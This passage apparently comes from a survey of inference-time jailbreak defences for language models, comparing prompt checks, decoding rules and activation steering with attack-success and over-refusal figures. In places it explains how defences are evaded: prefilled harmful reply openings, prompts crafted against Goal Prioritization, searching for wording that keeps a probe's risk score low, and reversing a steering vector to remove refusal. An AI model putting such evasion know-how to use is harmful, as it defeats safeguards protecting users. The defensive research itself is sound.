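### Seven attacks on three models

The same paper compares SAGE with the five earlier methods. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over seven attacks, and accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

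| Defence | Attack success: Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU: Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 67% | 57% | 69% | 72% | 75% |
| Self-Reminder | 50% | 43% | 25% | 68% | 75% | 68% |
| In-Context Defense | 66% | 50% | 11% | 69% | 73% | 70% |
| Goal Prioritization | 16% | 5% | 22% | 51% | 61% | 51% |
| Intention Analysis | 49% | 41% | 23% | 69% | 69% | 66% |
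| Self-Examination | 25% | 29% | 7% | 50% | 66% | 59% |
| SAGE | 5% | 1% | 1% | 66% | 71% | 72% |

SAGE has the lowest attack success rate on every model and loses at most three points on MMLU. Each of the seven attacks used only 50 requests, so 1% is three or four of the 350 replies. All of Gemma-2's 16 remaining failures came from PAIR and GPTFuzzer.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the older methods. The Goal Prioritization prompt lacks its two examples. Intention Analysis runs in a single call, with an instruction that the model need not explain the intention, so the model may never state it, as the original method meant it to. SAGE's prompt specifies the wording of refusals, which makes them easy to detect by phrase matching. By GPT-4o's harm scores, SAGE still comes first, with averages of 1.28, 1.08 and 1.06, but Goal Prioritization is close behind with 1.45, 1.17 and 1.33. The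 two measures also rank the other methods differently. On Llama-3.1, In-Context Defense does much better than Goal Prioritization by phrase matching (11% against 22%) but worse by harm score (1.71 against 1.33).

SAGE also stops more attacks than refusals based on the model's plain verdicts would. Refusing every ReNeLLM prompt that Qwen2.5-7B judged harmful would still have left 13.8% of the prompts answered harmfully, whereas about 1% of these attacks succeeded with SAGE. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures are 20.8% and 2%. The samples and graders differed, but the gap is large. The two checks may improve the model's judgement, or the prompt may make the model refuse any request in an unusual format, harmful or not. Testing harmless requests in the same formats, such as a half-empty table about baking bread, would help to settle this, but the study tested usefulness on exam questions, school mathematics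 and general instructions, and didn't use XSTest or OR-Bench.

The older methods can lower a model's scores on harmless questions. Goal Prioritization cut Gemma-2's MMLU score from 69% to 51% and Llama-3.1's from 75% to 51%. Ding and colleagues suspect that the models mistook harmless questions for harmful ones. The required format, with thoughts before the answer, could also have confused the scoring, but that would probably have lowered mathematics scores too, and Llama-3.1's only fell from 88% to 87%. MMLU includes medicine and law, where a model told to put safety first might well find reasons to refuse. The prompt lacked an example of a harmless question with a helpful answer, which might have prevented some of the drop.

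In-Context Defense only slightly lowered the three small models' MMLU scores, but it cut GPT-4o's score from 90% to 35%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the same example of a refusal, lost one point. Presumably the single example led GPT-4o to refuse harmless questions too. A developer could not have predicted GPT-4o's drop from the small models' results, so each new model needs its own test on harmless questions.

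### SAID: strip the request, then try it

SAID (Chen, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) rewrites a request in plain words and checks whether the model refuses it, without asking whether the request is harmful.

The first step is distillation. A prompt tells the model to act as an "intent extraction engine" and to state in one sentence what the user really wants, ignoring any story or justification. If the message is longer than 500 tokens, the software splits it into segments and distils each separately, so that a long fiction can't bury the request. In the second step, the software puts a short prefix such as "Can I" in front of each distilled intent $s_i$, sends it to the model as a new request, and checks the first 100 tokens of the reply for refusal phrases. The third step is a logical "or":

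$$D = \bigvee_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{IsRefusal}\big(M(\pi \oplus s_i)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $\pi$ is the prefix and $k$ is the number of intents. One refusal rejects the whole message. If there are no refusals, the model receives the original message with nothing added, so a harmless question that passes gets the ordinary answer. SAGE, by contrast, puts its instructions in front of every request.

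The method works because aligned models refuse most harmful requests that are short and plain. The choice of prefix matters a lot. Chen and colleagues tried 16 prefixes on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. With "Can I", the Guanaco model rejected 95% of the harmful prompts and handled 99% of the harmless ones properly. With "For my creative writing project, I need a description of", it rejected only 21% of the harmful ones, because that prefix is almost a jailbreak itself. The best prefix for Vicuna was "Teach me how to", so a developer has to repeat the search for each model.

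Across six attacks, SAID lowered the average harm score from 4.34 to 1.05 for Vicuna-7B and from 4.16 to 1.27 for Guanaco. Intention Analysis was about as safe on Vicuna (1.06) but worse on Guanaco (2.26). The defences differed more in how they affected ordinary answers. Llama-2-7B's average quality score on general instructions was 4.06 out of 5 without a defence, 4.00 with SAID, 2.41 with Intention Analysis and 2.08 with Self-Examination. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and Llama 2 was known for refusing too readily, so newer models may lose less quality.

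Distillation is still a weak spot because the model has to read the jailbreak to summarise it. If it summarises the request as help with a table, the second step has no harmful request to detect.

### RISA: correct the first reply only when needed

The methods so far mostly push towards refusal. RISA, from September 2026, tries to correct both unsafe replies and needless refusals, and it keeps the model's first reply unless there is strong evidence against it. It isn't purely a prompt method, because it relies on a linear probe that Chang and colleagues fitted for each model.

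The model first replies as usual, and RISA records whether the reply is a refusal. It then scores the user's prompt. Fixed rules give clearly harmless prompts 0.05 and clearly harmful ones 0.95. If no rule matches, the probe uses the activation at the prompt's last token to give a score between 0 and 1. If that activation is too unlike those in the fitting data, RISA ignores the probe and keeps the first reply. Otherwise it compares the score with two thresholds. Chang and colleagues set these so that no more than about 5% of harmful prompts should score below the lower one and no more than about 5% of harmless prompts above the upper one.

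| First reply | Score below the lower threshold | Score in between | Score above the upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Generate a new reply with safety guidance | Keep | Keep |
| Answer | Keep | Keep | Replace with a fixed refusal |

Using a fixed refusal is more reliable than asking the model for a new reply, because the model may refuse again. On 200 harmless OR-Bench prompts, RISA had Qwen3-4B reconsider 84 needless refusals, but the over-refusal rate fell only from 55% to 46%, so most of the new replies seem to have been refusals too.

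RISA raised three small models' refusal rates for harmful prompts by 12 to 44 percentage points on all three test sets. Some of these extra refusals did not make the models safer. On the Do-Not-Answer set, Qwen3-4B's refusals rose from 55% to 92%, but its rate of unsafe answers was already 0%, so RISA only replaced harmless replies with refusals. The HarmBench results are more convincing because Llama-3.2-3B's rate of unsafe answers fell from 29% to 2%.

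The method was designed to undo needless refusals, but it also added some, at least on prompts written to look alarming. Over-refusal on XSTest rose for all three models, from 12% to 15%, 4% to 14% and 7% to 13%, although only the second increase was statistically significant. On OR-Bench, over-refusal fell for two models and rose for the other.

### Time, obedience and old attacks

Extra text in the prompt adds little time, because a model processes its input much faster than it writes. Extra calls and extra writing add more. In Ding and colleagues' timings on Gemma-2, SAGE took 7.0 seconds per prompt and Self-Examination took 27.1. But half of their timing sample was attacks, which a strict defence refuses in one sentence, so SAGE's advantage would be smaller in ordinary traffic. They also give no time for the undefended model.

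Chen and colleagues criticise this way of measuring for the same reason and report time per token instead. By that measure, SAID adds 4% to 34%, while Intention Analysis roughly doubles the time. Time per token can also mislead, because it spreads the time spent distilling and probing over a long answer, whereas the user has to wait for both before the first word appears. RISA added at most 10% to generation time, not counting the time spent scoring prompts.

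All the prompt methods depend on the model following instructions, which stronger models do better. On GPT-4o, two attacks succeeded 85% of the time without a defence. Self-Reminder reduced this to 42%, but Intention Analysis reduced it to 2%, and Goal Prioritization and SAGE to 0%. Once a model follows instructions that well, it seems to matter little which explicit check is used. However, the model reads the attacker's instructions in the same text as the developer's, and a capable model may follow them just as carefully.

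The figures also come almost entirely from attacks that existed before the defence did. The attacks on SAGE and SAID were all published earlier, and RISA's harmful test prompts were mostly plain requests, not jailbreaks. Zhang, Yang and colleagues wrote four prompts aimed at Goal Prioritization. One apologised for an earlier oversight and told the model to put users' questions first. The attack success rate against ChatGPT rose from 3.6% to 7.8%, and from 5% to 16% for jailbreaks that made the model play several roles. An attacker who adapts to the defence over many attempts could do much more than these four handwritten prompts.

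## Interventions on token choice during generation

A defence prompt works only if the model follows it. Decoding methods act after the model has computed its logits and before the software picks a token. The attacker's text still influences those logits, but it can't stop the software from applying a rule to them.

When a model is under attack, the openings of a refusal are often still among its likely next tokens, so a decoding rule can produce a refusal by raising their scores far enough. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examined the first token of Vicuna's reply under a GCG attack. "Sure" was by far the most likely choice, but "Sorry" and other openings of a refusal were still among the top candidates.

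### One model under two prompts

Contrastive decoding runs a model twice on the same request, under conditions that differ in one respect, and uses the difference in logits to choose the next token. ROSE, from Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, varies the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instruction to the model. One run has an ordinary prompt asking for helpful and safe answers. The other has a "reverse prompt" describing a dishonest assistant that must obey every command and ignore moral and legal limits. The software then subtracts part of the second run's logits from the first:

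$$y_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}\big[\ell(y_t \mid s, x, y_{<t}) - \alpha\,\ell(y_t \mid \hat{s}, x, y_{<t})\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is a logit, $x$ is the request, $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far, $s$ is the ordinary prompt and $\hat{s}$ is the reverse prompt. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and Zhong and colleagues used 0.5 for written answers.

Suppose the ordinary prompt gives "Sure" a logit of 3 and "Sorry" a logit of 2, while the reverse prompt gives them 5 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the new logits are $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$ and $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$. If these were the only two tokens, the chance of "Sorry" would rise from 27% to 73%. Most tokens in a harmless answer have similar logits under both prompts, so subtraction shrinks the gaps between the tokens' logits without changing their order. With $\alpha$ above 1, subtraction would reverse the order, which probably explains why performance fell when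 Zhong and colleagues tried $\alpha = 1.1$.

ROSE helped most with models that had little safety training. The share of Alpaca-13B's replies that ChatGPT judged harmless rose from 60% to 74% on one set of harmful questions and from 72% to 85% on another. On CValues, a Chinese multiple-choice test of values, Alpaca-7B gained 3.7 percentage points but Qwen-chat-7B, which already had safety training, gained only 0.06. Alpaca-7B's score on MMLU, a test of general ability, barely changed, from 47.7% to 47.9%. Zhong and colleagues report results for XSTest's unsafe prompts but not its safe ones, so ROSE's effect on over-refusal is unknown.

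The reverse prompt may matter less than ROSE's name suggests. On CValues, Alpaca-7B scored 68.8% with ordinary decoding and 72.5% with ROSE. It scored 71.7% when the second prompt was nonsense about a juggler, and 71.4% when the second run had no system prompt. Most of the gain on CValues therefore came from strengthening the ordinary prompt's effect, regardless of the contrast used. The choice of second prompt mattered more on the English half of SafetyBench, another multiple-choice test, where the reverse prompt raised the score from 60.2% to 60.7% and an empty prompt lowered it to 55.1%.

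### Methods that need a second, fine-tuned model

SafeDecoding contrasts two models instead of two prompts. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of a model on the original's own refusals of 36 harmful requests. This "expert" refuses much more readily than the original, but the fine-tuning means the method isn't strictly training-free.

At each step, the software considers only tokens that rank high in both models, and scores them by

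$$P(x) = p_{\text{original}}(x) + \alpha\,\big(p_{\text{expert}}(x) - p_{\text{original}}(x)\big)$$

with $\alpha = 3$. If the original gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.10 and the expert gives it 0.30, its new score is $0.10 + 3 \times 0.20 = 0.70$, before the software rescales the scores to add up to 1. SafeDecoding does this for the first two tokens only and then returns to normal decoding. That keeps the extra time per token to 3% for Llama 2 and 7% for Vicuna, and it makes use of the fact that safety training mostly affects how replies begin.

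On Vicuna, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% for DeepInception and from 88% to 4% for PAIR. But two tokens aren't always enough, since in 31 of 250 responses the model began by refusing and then complied.

SafeDecoding's side effects were also larger than Xu and colleagues' own tests suggested. They found that it lowered Llama 2's score on MT-Bench, a test of general instruction-following, by only 5%. But in *SAFEINFER*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) found that it raised Llama 2's over-refusal rate on XSTest from 18% to 80%. (Their definition of this rate mentions compliance where it must mean refusal.)

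SafeInfer has two stages, and only the first is training-free. The first stage averages the outputs of selected attention heads over about 100 prompts that pair harmful questions with safe answers, then adds the resulting vector to the model's activations at one layer. The second stage fine-tunes another copy of the model on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, and uses that copy as an example of what to avoid.

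The software merges the first model's distribution with the harmful model's by taking the larger probability for each token and rescaling. It then subtracts 0.99 times the merged distribution from the first model's. If the first model gives "Sorry" 0.40 and "Sure" 0.60, and the harmful model gives them 0.02 and 0.98, the larger values are 0.40 and 0.98, which rescale to 0.29 and 0.71. Subtraction leaves about 0.11 for "Sorry" and −0.10 for "Sure", so the reply starts with "Sorry".

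Most of SafeInfer's protection comes from the stage that needs training. On a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2's attack success rate was 49% without a defence, 24% with the vector alone, 5% with the harmful model alone and 4% with both. On another set, the vector alone slightly increased the attack success rate. SafeInfer caused far fewer refusals of harmless requests than SafeDecoding, raising Llama 2's over-refusal rate on XSTest from 18% to 20%.

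Banerjee and colleagues also tested Self-CD, a training-free method related to ROSE that contrasts one model's outputs with and without a safety prompt. For Llama 2, Self-CD's attack success rate on AdvBench was 3.3%, nearly as low as SafeInfer's 2.7%. For Mistral, which has weaker safety training, Self-CD lowered the rate from 65% to 32%, and SafeInfer lowered it to 22%. Contrasting two prompts can only amplify a difference the model already makes between them, whereas a fine-tuned copy can supply a larger difference.

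### AISA's rule: change the logits in proportion to the risk

The methods above apply the same correction to every request. AISA corrects only when its risk score $q$, the average from probes on 16 attention heads, indicates that the prompt is harmful. With $l$ for the original logits, the new logits are

$$\tilde{l} = \begin{cases} l & q \le 0.4 \\ l + \lambda(q)\,(C_{\text{safe}} - l) & 0.4 < q < 0.85 \\ \text{logits that force a fixed refusal} & q \ge 0.85 \end{cases}$$

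$C_{\text{safe}}$ is a set of target logits that favours a stock refusal, and $\lambda(q)$ grows with the risk. The middle line is a weighted average, because $l + \lambda(C_{\text{safe}} - l) = (1-\lambda)\,l + \lambda\,C_{\text{safe}}$.

Take a prompt of middling risk for which "Sure" has a logit of 2.0 and "Sorry" 1.0, with safe targets of 0 and 4 and $\lambda = 0.5$. The new logits are

$$\text{Sure: } 2.0 + 0.5\,(0 - 2.0) = 1.0, \qquad \text{Sorry: } 1.0 + 0.5\,(4 - 1.0) = 2.5$$

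Counting only these two tokens, the chance of "Sorry" rises from 27% to 82%. The two tokens would be equally likely at $\lambda = 0.2$, so a small correction can change how a reply opens when the model is already close to refusing.

Song and colleagues tested the rule mainly on models with little or no safety training, grading replies from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully helpful to the attacker). On AdvBench, AISA lowered the average score of an uncensored Mistral-7B from 3.47 to 1.01, while the ordinary safety-trained Mistral scored 1.66. It also lowered the average for a Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for malicious use from 2.07 to 1.03. SAGE, the prompt that makes a model judge each request first, lowered the uncensored Mistral's score only to 2.75, probably because it relies on the model to refuse, whereas AISA writes the refusal itself when the risk is high.

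AISA wasn't always the best option. An uncensored Llama 2 with AISA scored worse than the ordinary safety-trained Llama 2 on all seven test sets. In-Context Defense, which gives the model an example of a refusal, beat AISA on the unsafe XSTest prompts for the uncensored Mistral (1.07 against 1.28, where lower is better).

Song and colleagues compared the gradual middle region with a simple cut-off on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B. Refusing everything above 0.5 caused 23 needless refusals among XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, while the graded rule caused 14. The graded rule's average harm score on their main test set was only slightly higher, at 1.30 compared with 1.24. Lowering the graded rule's bottom threshold from 0.4 to 0.15 reduced the harm score to 1.12 but raised the needless refusals to 47.

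General ability hardly changed. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU was 71.44% with and without AISA, and its accuracy on a harder version of the exam moved from 54.93% to 54.90%. This is expected, because the rule does nothing below a score of 0.4 and few exam questions score higher.

AISA computes its risk score from the prompt alone and has no later check, so it can miss a harmful answer to a prompt that looks harmless. Song and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the defence. An attacker who knew about it and had a copy of the model and its probes could search for wording that keeps the score below 0.4.

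### Any-Depth Alignment: a second chance to refuse

An attacker who can write the opening of the assistant's reply can get harmful answers without a clever prompt. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that refused nearly all AdvBench requests refused fewer than 10% once the reply contained 25 harmful tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens.

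The remedy uses the assistant header, where safety training has taught the model to refuse. Inserting the header again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse when it would otherwise have continued. By then the context contains several paragraphs of harmful text as well as the request, so the evidence of harm is much stronger than at the start.

The generative form needs no preparation and works as follows:

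1. About every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation so far. It reuses the calculations already stored for earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to process the text again.
2. It adds the assistant header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens.
3. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software shows it to the user and stops the original answer. If not, it throws the copy away and the answer continues.

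The second form replaces the 20 tokens with a linear probe. The software adds the header, runs the model over it once, and reads the activation at one of the header's tokens. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues fitted the probe for each model on 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful, taking activations every 25 tokens. It classified more than 99.5% of held-out examples correctly.

The header itself seems to matter. Probes that read the last token of the answer, with no header added, were clearly less accurate in every model family tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, a newline in place of the header also gave a weaker signal, so the benefit doesn't come just from interrupting the text. The word "assistant" within the header often worked best. After several hundred tokens, though, the harmful material is explicit, so high accuracy at that point is little evidence of how well the model recognises disguised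 requests.

Safety-trained models rarely write long harmful answers, so to test long harmful openings the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with every request. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B when its reply already began with 500 tokens of such an answer. The ranges cover four sets of harmful requests. "Deep alignment" is Qi and colleagues' method of training on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, and "self-defence" is a form of Self-Examination.

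| Defence | Harmful answers stopped | Refused or flagged: XSTest | Refused or flagged: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1% | 14.0% | 0.2% |
| Deep alignment | 47–61% | 12.8% | 0.3% |
| Self-defence | 95–99% | 20.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91–95% | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 96–100% | 8.6% | 3.1% |
| Any-Depth, generative | 79–94% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Any-Depth, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

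The probe did best in the first two columns, and it stayed near 100% for openings of up to 2,500 tokens. Deep alignment helped with short openings, but its effect faded as they got longer, presumably because its training examples switched to refusals early on.

The over-refusal figures for the guard models and Any-Depth Alignment count only the checker's false alarms, so the probe can score 0.4% on a model that refuses 14% of the same prompts by itself. A user would still see most of those refusals, because the checker does not recover good answers that the model declined to write.

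The probe checks the model's answer rather than the request, which a jailbreak can disguise. With a check every 25 tokens, it cut the average success rate of four jailbreak attacks on Gemma-2 from over 50% to 2%. Deep alignment made almost no difference to Gemma-2 under AutoDAN, which succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 92% for the original model.

The probe also kept working after the model was trained further. When the reply began with 100 harmful tokens, 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the deeply aligned Gemma-2's refusal rate from 90% to 10%. With the probe, the rate was still above 99% after 1,000 such steps. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, the refusal rate with the probe was about 90% for Gemma-2 and close to 100% for Llama 2.

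The generative form depends much more on how well the model has learned to refuse. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens, but did worse on less aligned models such as a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. The probe still worked nearly perfectly on the DeepSeek model, so the activations distinguished harmful answers even when the model would not go on to refuse. The 20-token limit may be part of the problem, since a reasoning model tends to think at length before answering and might not reach a refusal in that space.

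### Reading harm from an unfinished disclaimer

Models under attack sometimes write a harmful answer and then add a warning that it is illegal. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, turn this habit into a detector called SafeProbing. At some steps during generation, the software temporarily adds "Note that this is" to the answer and measures how readily the model would continue with "illegal and unethical". The measure is the average loss over the $n$ tokens $d_1, \dots, d_n$ of that phrase:

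$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(d_i \mid \text{request, answer so far, "Note that this is"}, d_{<i})$$

A low loss means that the phrase fits. If the loss drops below 2.0 (a typical probability of about 14% per token) at any check, the software stops and returns a fixed refusal. The method needs only the probability of a given piece of text, not access to activations.

The timing of the checks affects how many attacks they stop. In one example, the prompt asked for a guide to identity theft, supposedly to help prevent it. The loss was 4.37 after the polite introduction and fell to 0.16 after the first real instructions. It rose to 5.29 after a closing paragraph on protecting oneself, because a disclaimer no longer fitted there, so a single check at the end would have missed the harmful instructions. In the main version, checking only at the end stopped 29% of AutoDAN-Turbo attacks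 on Qwen2.5-7B, while checking at a random 5% of steps stopped 93%.

That main version requires training, because it fine-tunes a copy of the model on about 1,000 examples to make the signal clearer. The copy is used for the checks while the original writes the answer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also tested the method without training, at several thresholds. The attack success rates here are averages over three of the harder attacks, and over-refusal is measured on the harmless XSTest prompts.

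| Version and threshold | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | Over-refusal | Mistral-7B: attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82% | not given | 89% | not given |
| Untrained, 1.0 | 25% | 4% | 31% | 1% |
| Untrained, 1.5 | 15% | 6% | 20% | 2% |
| Untrained, 2.0 | 10% | 9% | 13% | 7% |
| Untrained, 2.5 | 7% | 15% | 7% | 20% |
| Fine-tuned, 2.0 | 7% | 7% | 2% | 4% |

The method achieves most of its effect without training. Fine-tuning mainly improves the trade-off between the two errors, especially for Mistral. Results were less consistent on three other models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B. An attack called DRA, which disguises a harmful request and has the model reconstruct it, still succeeded about half the time against the untrained version on these models.

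In the same experiments, SafeDecoding lowered the average success rate of seven attacks only from 69% to 67% on Qwen2.5 and from 88% to 81% on Mistral. Zhao, Wang and colleagues had to train their own experts for these models, so poor experts may partly explain the small reductions. Most of the attacks also differed from the ones Xu and colleagues used.

The loss must partly reflect how familiar the phrase is as a disclaimer, as well as how harmful the answer is. On the same set of attacks, Qwen's average loss was 0.58 for "illegal and unethical" but 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful", though the second phrase is just as true of the answers. A detector built on the word "illegal" might also do less well with material that is dangerous but lawful, such as encouragement to self-harm.

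### Delay and access

The methods differ widely in what they require of the system running the model.

| Method | Preparation | Access during generation | Reported or implied cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSE | A reverse prompt | Logits | Two runs of the model per token |
| SafeDecoding | A fine-tuned refusing copy | Logits of both models | 3–7% more time per token |
| SafeInfer | A vector and a fine-tuned harmful copy | Activations, logits of both models | A second model throughout |
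| AISA | 16 small probes | Activations and logits | Described as negligible |
| Any-Depth, generative | None | Inserting a header mid-reply | Up to 20 extra tokens per check |
| Any-Depth, probe | One probe | Activations | About 25 ms per check |
| SafeProbing | A threshold, optionally a fine-tuned copy | Probability of a chosen phrase | 12–48% more time |

SafeProbing took 12% more time when it checked 5% of steps and 48% more when it checked 20%. Self-Examination took 30% more in the same test.

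For a 10,000-token answer, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues report that a guard model needs nearly 500 ms and 938 MB of memory, while their probe needs about 25 ms and 2–3 MB. The guard in this comparison rereads the whole answer at each check. A guard that kept its earlier calculations would need less time, but its weights would still take up memory.

People who run their own copy of a model can use any of these methods, but they can also switch them off. For customers of a closed model, the generative form of Any-Depth Alignment is the most promising because it doesn't require access to activations or logits. It does require an interface that lets customers continue a reply from a point they choose.

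Most chat services show an answer as the model writes it, so a check partway through can't remove text the user has already read. With a check every 100 tokens, a user might read a paragraph of harmful instructions before the refusal appears. The operator can check more often or hold back each stretch of text until it passes, but this makes the reply slower or less smooth. AISA avoids this problem by scoring the prompt before the model starts to answer, though the prompt alone provides less evidence.

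## Adding a refusal direction to the model's activations

Activation steering acts earlier than decoding methods do, on the residual stream. The simplest version, fixed steering, adds the same vector to every request:

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $r$ is the refusal direction (usually the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless ones) and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Jailbreaks often weaken the model's refusal signal, and adding some of it back is meant to make the model refuse.

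### Layer, tokens and strength

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) describes how Arditi and colleagues' procedure chooses $r$ from the candidates at different layers and template positions. The procedure picks the candidate whose removal leaves the fewest refusals of harmful prompts, provided that adding it causes at least some refusals of harmless prompts and removing it barely changes the model's next-token probabilities on those prompts. The procedure therefore selects mainly for disabling refusal, which is what an attacker wants. A defender wants a direction that works well when added, but the procedure only requires that adding it causes some refusals.

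The best layer for adding the vector tends to be in the middle of the model. Cheng and colleagues got their best vectors from layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 of Qwen 3 8B. Early layers are less suitable because they haven't yet separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, plotted activations from Llama-3.1-8B and found the two still mixed together at layer 4. A vector added near the end leaves few layers to turn it into a refusal.

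Arditi and colleagues added the vector at every token position in the chosen layer. Cheng and colleagues did the same and kept adding it at each new token as the model wrote its reply.

When the steering direction is a difference of means, setting $\alpha = 1$ moves the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. A much smaller $\alpha$ may do nothing, and a much larger one makes the text incoherent. Canesse and colleagues therefore chose $\alpha$ on validation prompts, to get as many refusals as possible without too much damage to the meaning of the replies.

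Fixed steering can stop nearly every attack. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested it as a baseline for its own method, using seven jailbreak attacks on 100 AdvBench requests. Steering cut the average attack success rate from 52% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 79% to 0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 75% to 1% for Gemma-2-9B.

Adding the direction made the models much less useful. Llama refused 96% of XSTest's harmless prompts at least in part, up from 8%, and Gemma refused 94%. Qwen refused only 28%, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 96% to 1%. The grader counted any attempt at an answer as compliance, however wrong, so Qwen was probably writing nonsense instead of refusing. Llama still solved 65% of the mathematics problems, down from 81%, which suggests that it mostly refused prompts that looked harmful.

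Lowering the strength doesn't solve this, because adding the same amount to every prompt's activation along $r$ doesn't change which prompts measure higher. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation measures more than 2 along $r$. A jailbreak prompt measures 1.2, and an innocent question about killing a Python process measures 1.5. Adding 0.9 takes the jailbreak to 2.1, so the model refuses it, but it also takes the question to 2.4. Any amount large enough to make the model refuse the jailbreak also makes it refuse the question, because the question started higher.

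### What the added vector does inside the model

Cheng and colleagues traced how the vector produces refusals. An attention head computes scores, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token, and values, which are the information it takes from those tokens. The researchers steered three models while replacing either the scores or the values with those from an unsteered run.

With steering intact, the models refused 97% to 100% of 100 harmless everyday prompts, and they still refused 86% to 97% with the attention scores frozen. Freezing the values cut refusals to 43% for Gemma, 1% for Llama and 51% for Qwen. Steering therefore works mostly by changing the information that attention heads pass on, and hardly at all by changing which tokens they draw on.

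A little algebra shows why the scores matter so little. A head's scores $a_j$ add up to 1, and steering adds the same vector at every token. If $W$ is the matrix that the head applies to what it reads, then, ignoring a rescaling step,

$$\sum_j a_j W(h_j + \alpha r) = \sum_j a_j W h_j + \alpha W r$$

The extra term $\alpha W r$ doesn't depend on the prompt or on which tokens the head attends to. Removing only this term weakened steering by 47% on average, across experiments that added or subtracted the vector. Removing the vector's direct effect on the MLPs weakened steering by 45%.

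The researchers also converted each head's term into words using the matrix that normally turns a final activation into logits. For one head in Gemma, the top words included "prohibition" and "forbidding", and for another they included "never". The researchers selected these examples from each head's top 20, so the full lists are less clearly about prohibition. Still, fixed steering seems to add much the same idea of prohibition whether the user asks about bombs or yoga.

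Cheng and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each component of the vector contributed, then set the least useful ones to zero. They could remove about 85% of the components for Gemma, 88% for Qwen and 96% for Llama and keep most of the effect. In one test on Llama, they disabled refusal by subtracting a vector with only 9 of its 3,072 components left, and the attack success rate was only about 5% lower than with the full vector. Removing up to about 40% of the components at random also did little harm, so the signal is concentrated in a few components but also partly redundant.

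The study covers models of up to 8 billion parameters and steers each at a single layer. It explains little about what the MLPs do with the vector, although they account for a large share of the effect.

### Jailbreak Antidote: shift a few components

Shen and colleagues had already used this concentration to build a defence. They collect activations at the last token of harmful and harmless prompts, then use principal component analysis to find the direction $d$ along which the activations vary most. This direction separates the two groups if harmfulness is the biggest difference between the prompts, which is likely when the prompts are well chosen.

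A mask $m$ then keeps the components of $d$ with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(d \odot m)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying component by component. If $d = (0.1, -0.9, 0.05, 0.4)$ and the mask keeps only the second of these four components, only the second number in the model's activation changes, by $-0.9\alpha$. Shen and colleagues usually kept 5% of the components, or about 205 of the 4,096 in an activation of Llama-3.1-8B. They applied the shift at the last token, in several layers.

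The method uses only some components, but it adds the same vector to the activations for every prompt. It fits no parameters beyond the direction, though the developer has to choose $\alpha$ and the share of components to keep.

The tests used ten attacks on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. The average attack success rate fell from 39% to 0% for Llama-3-70B, from 31% to 1% for Llama-3-8B and from 45% to 5% for Qwen-2-7B. Results were weaker for Llama-3.1-8B (37% to 22%) and Gemma-2-9B (46% to 22%). On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to everyday instructions, the defended models won between 47% and 54% of comparisons with the originals, with 50% meaning no change.

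Shen and colleagues report results for nine models, but the figures for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B are identical except for one decimal place, so at least one set is presumably a copying error.

It isn't clear how much the mask helps. At a given $\alpha$, shifting every component lowered answer quality far more than shifting 5% of them, but a masked vector is also shorter, so it changes the activations less. When Shen and colleagues plotted safety against answer quality for Llama-3.1-8B, shifting 5% and shifting 100% gave nearly the same curve. Shifting only 0.5% didn't improve safety much.

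Sheng and colleagues found that Jailbreak Antidote raised refusals of harmless prompts by 8 to 11 percentage points on three models in XSTest, a harder test of over-refusal than everyday instructions. Reversing the sign of $\alpha$ turns the defence into an attack, as it does with fixed steering.

### CAST: a switch

To treat requests differently, a method has to make the strength depend on the activation:

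$$h' = h + g(h)\,r$$

In fixed steering, $g$ is a constant. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, made it a switch that is either off or fully on. Their method, CAST, uses a condition vector $c$ to detect a kind of request and a separate refusal vector to act on it:

$$g(h) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(h, c) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

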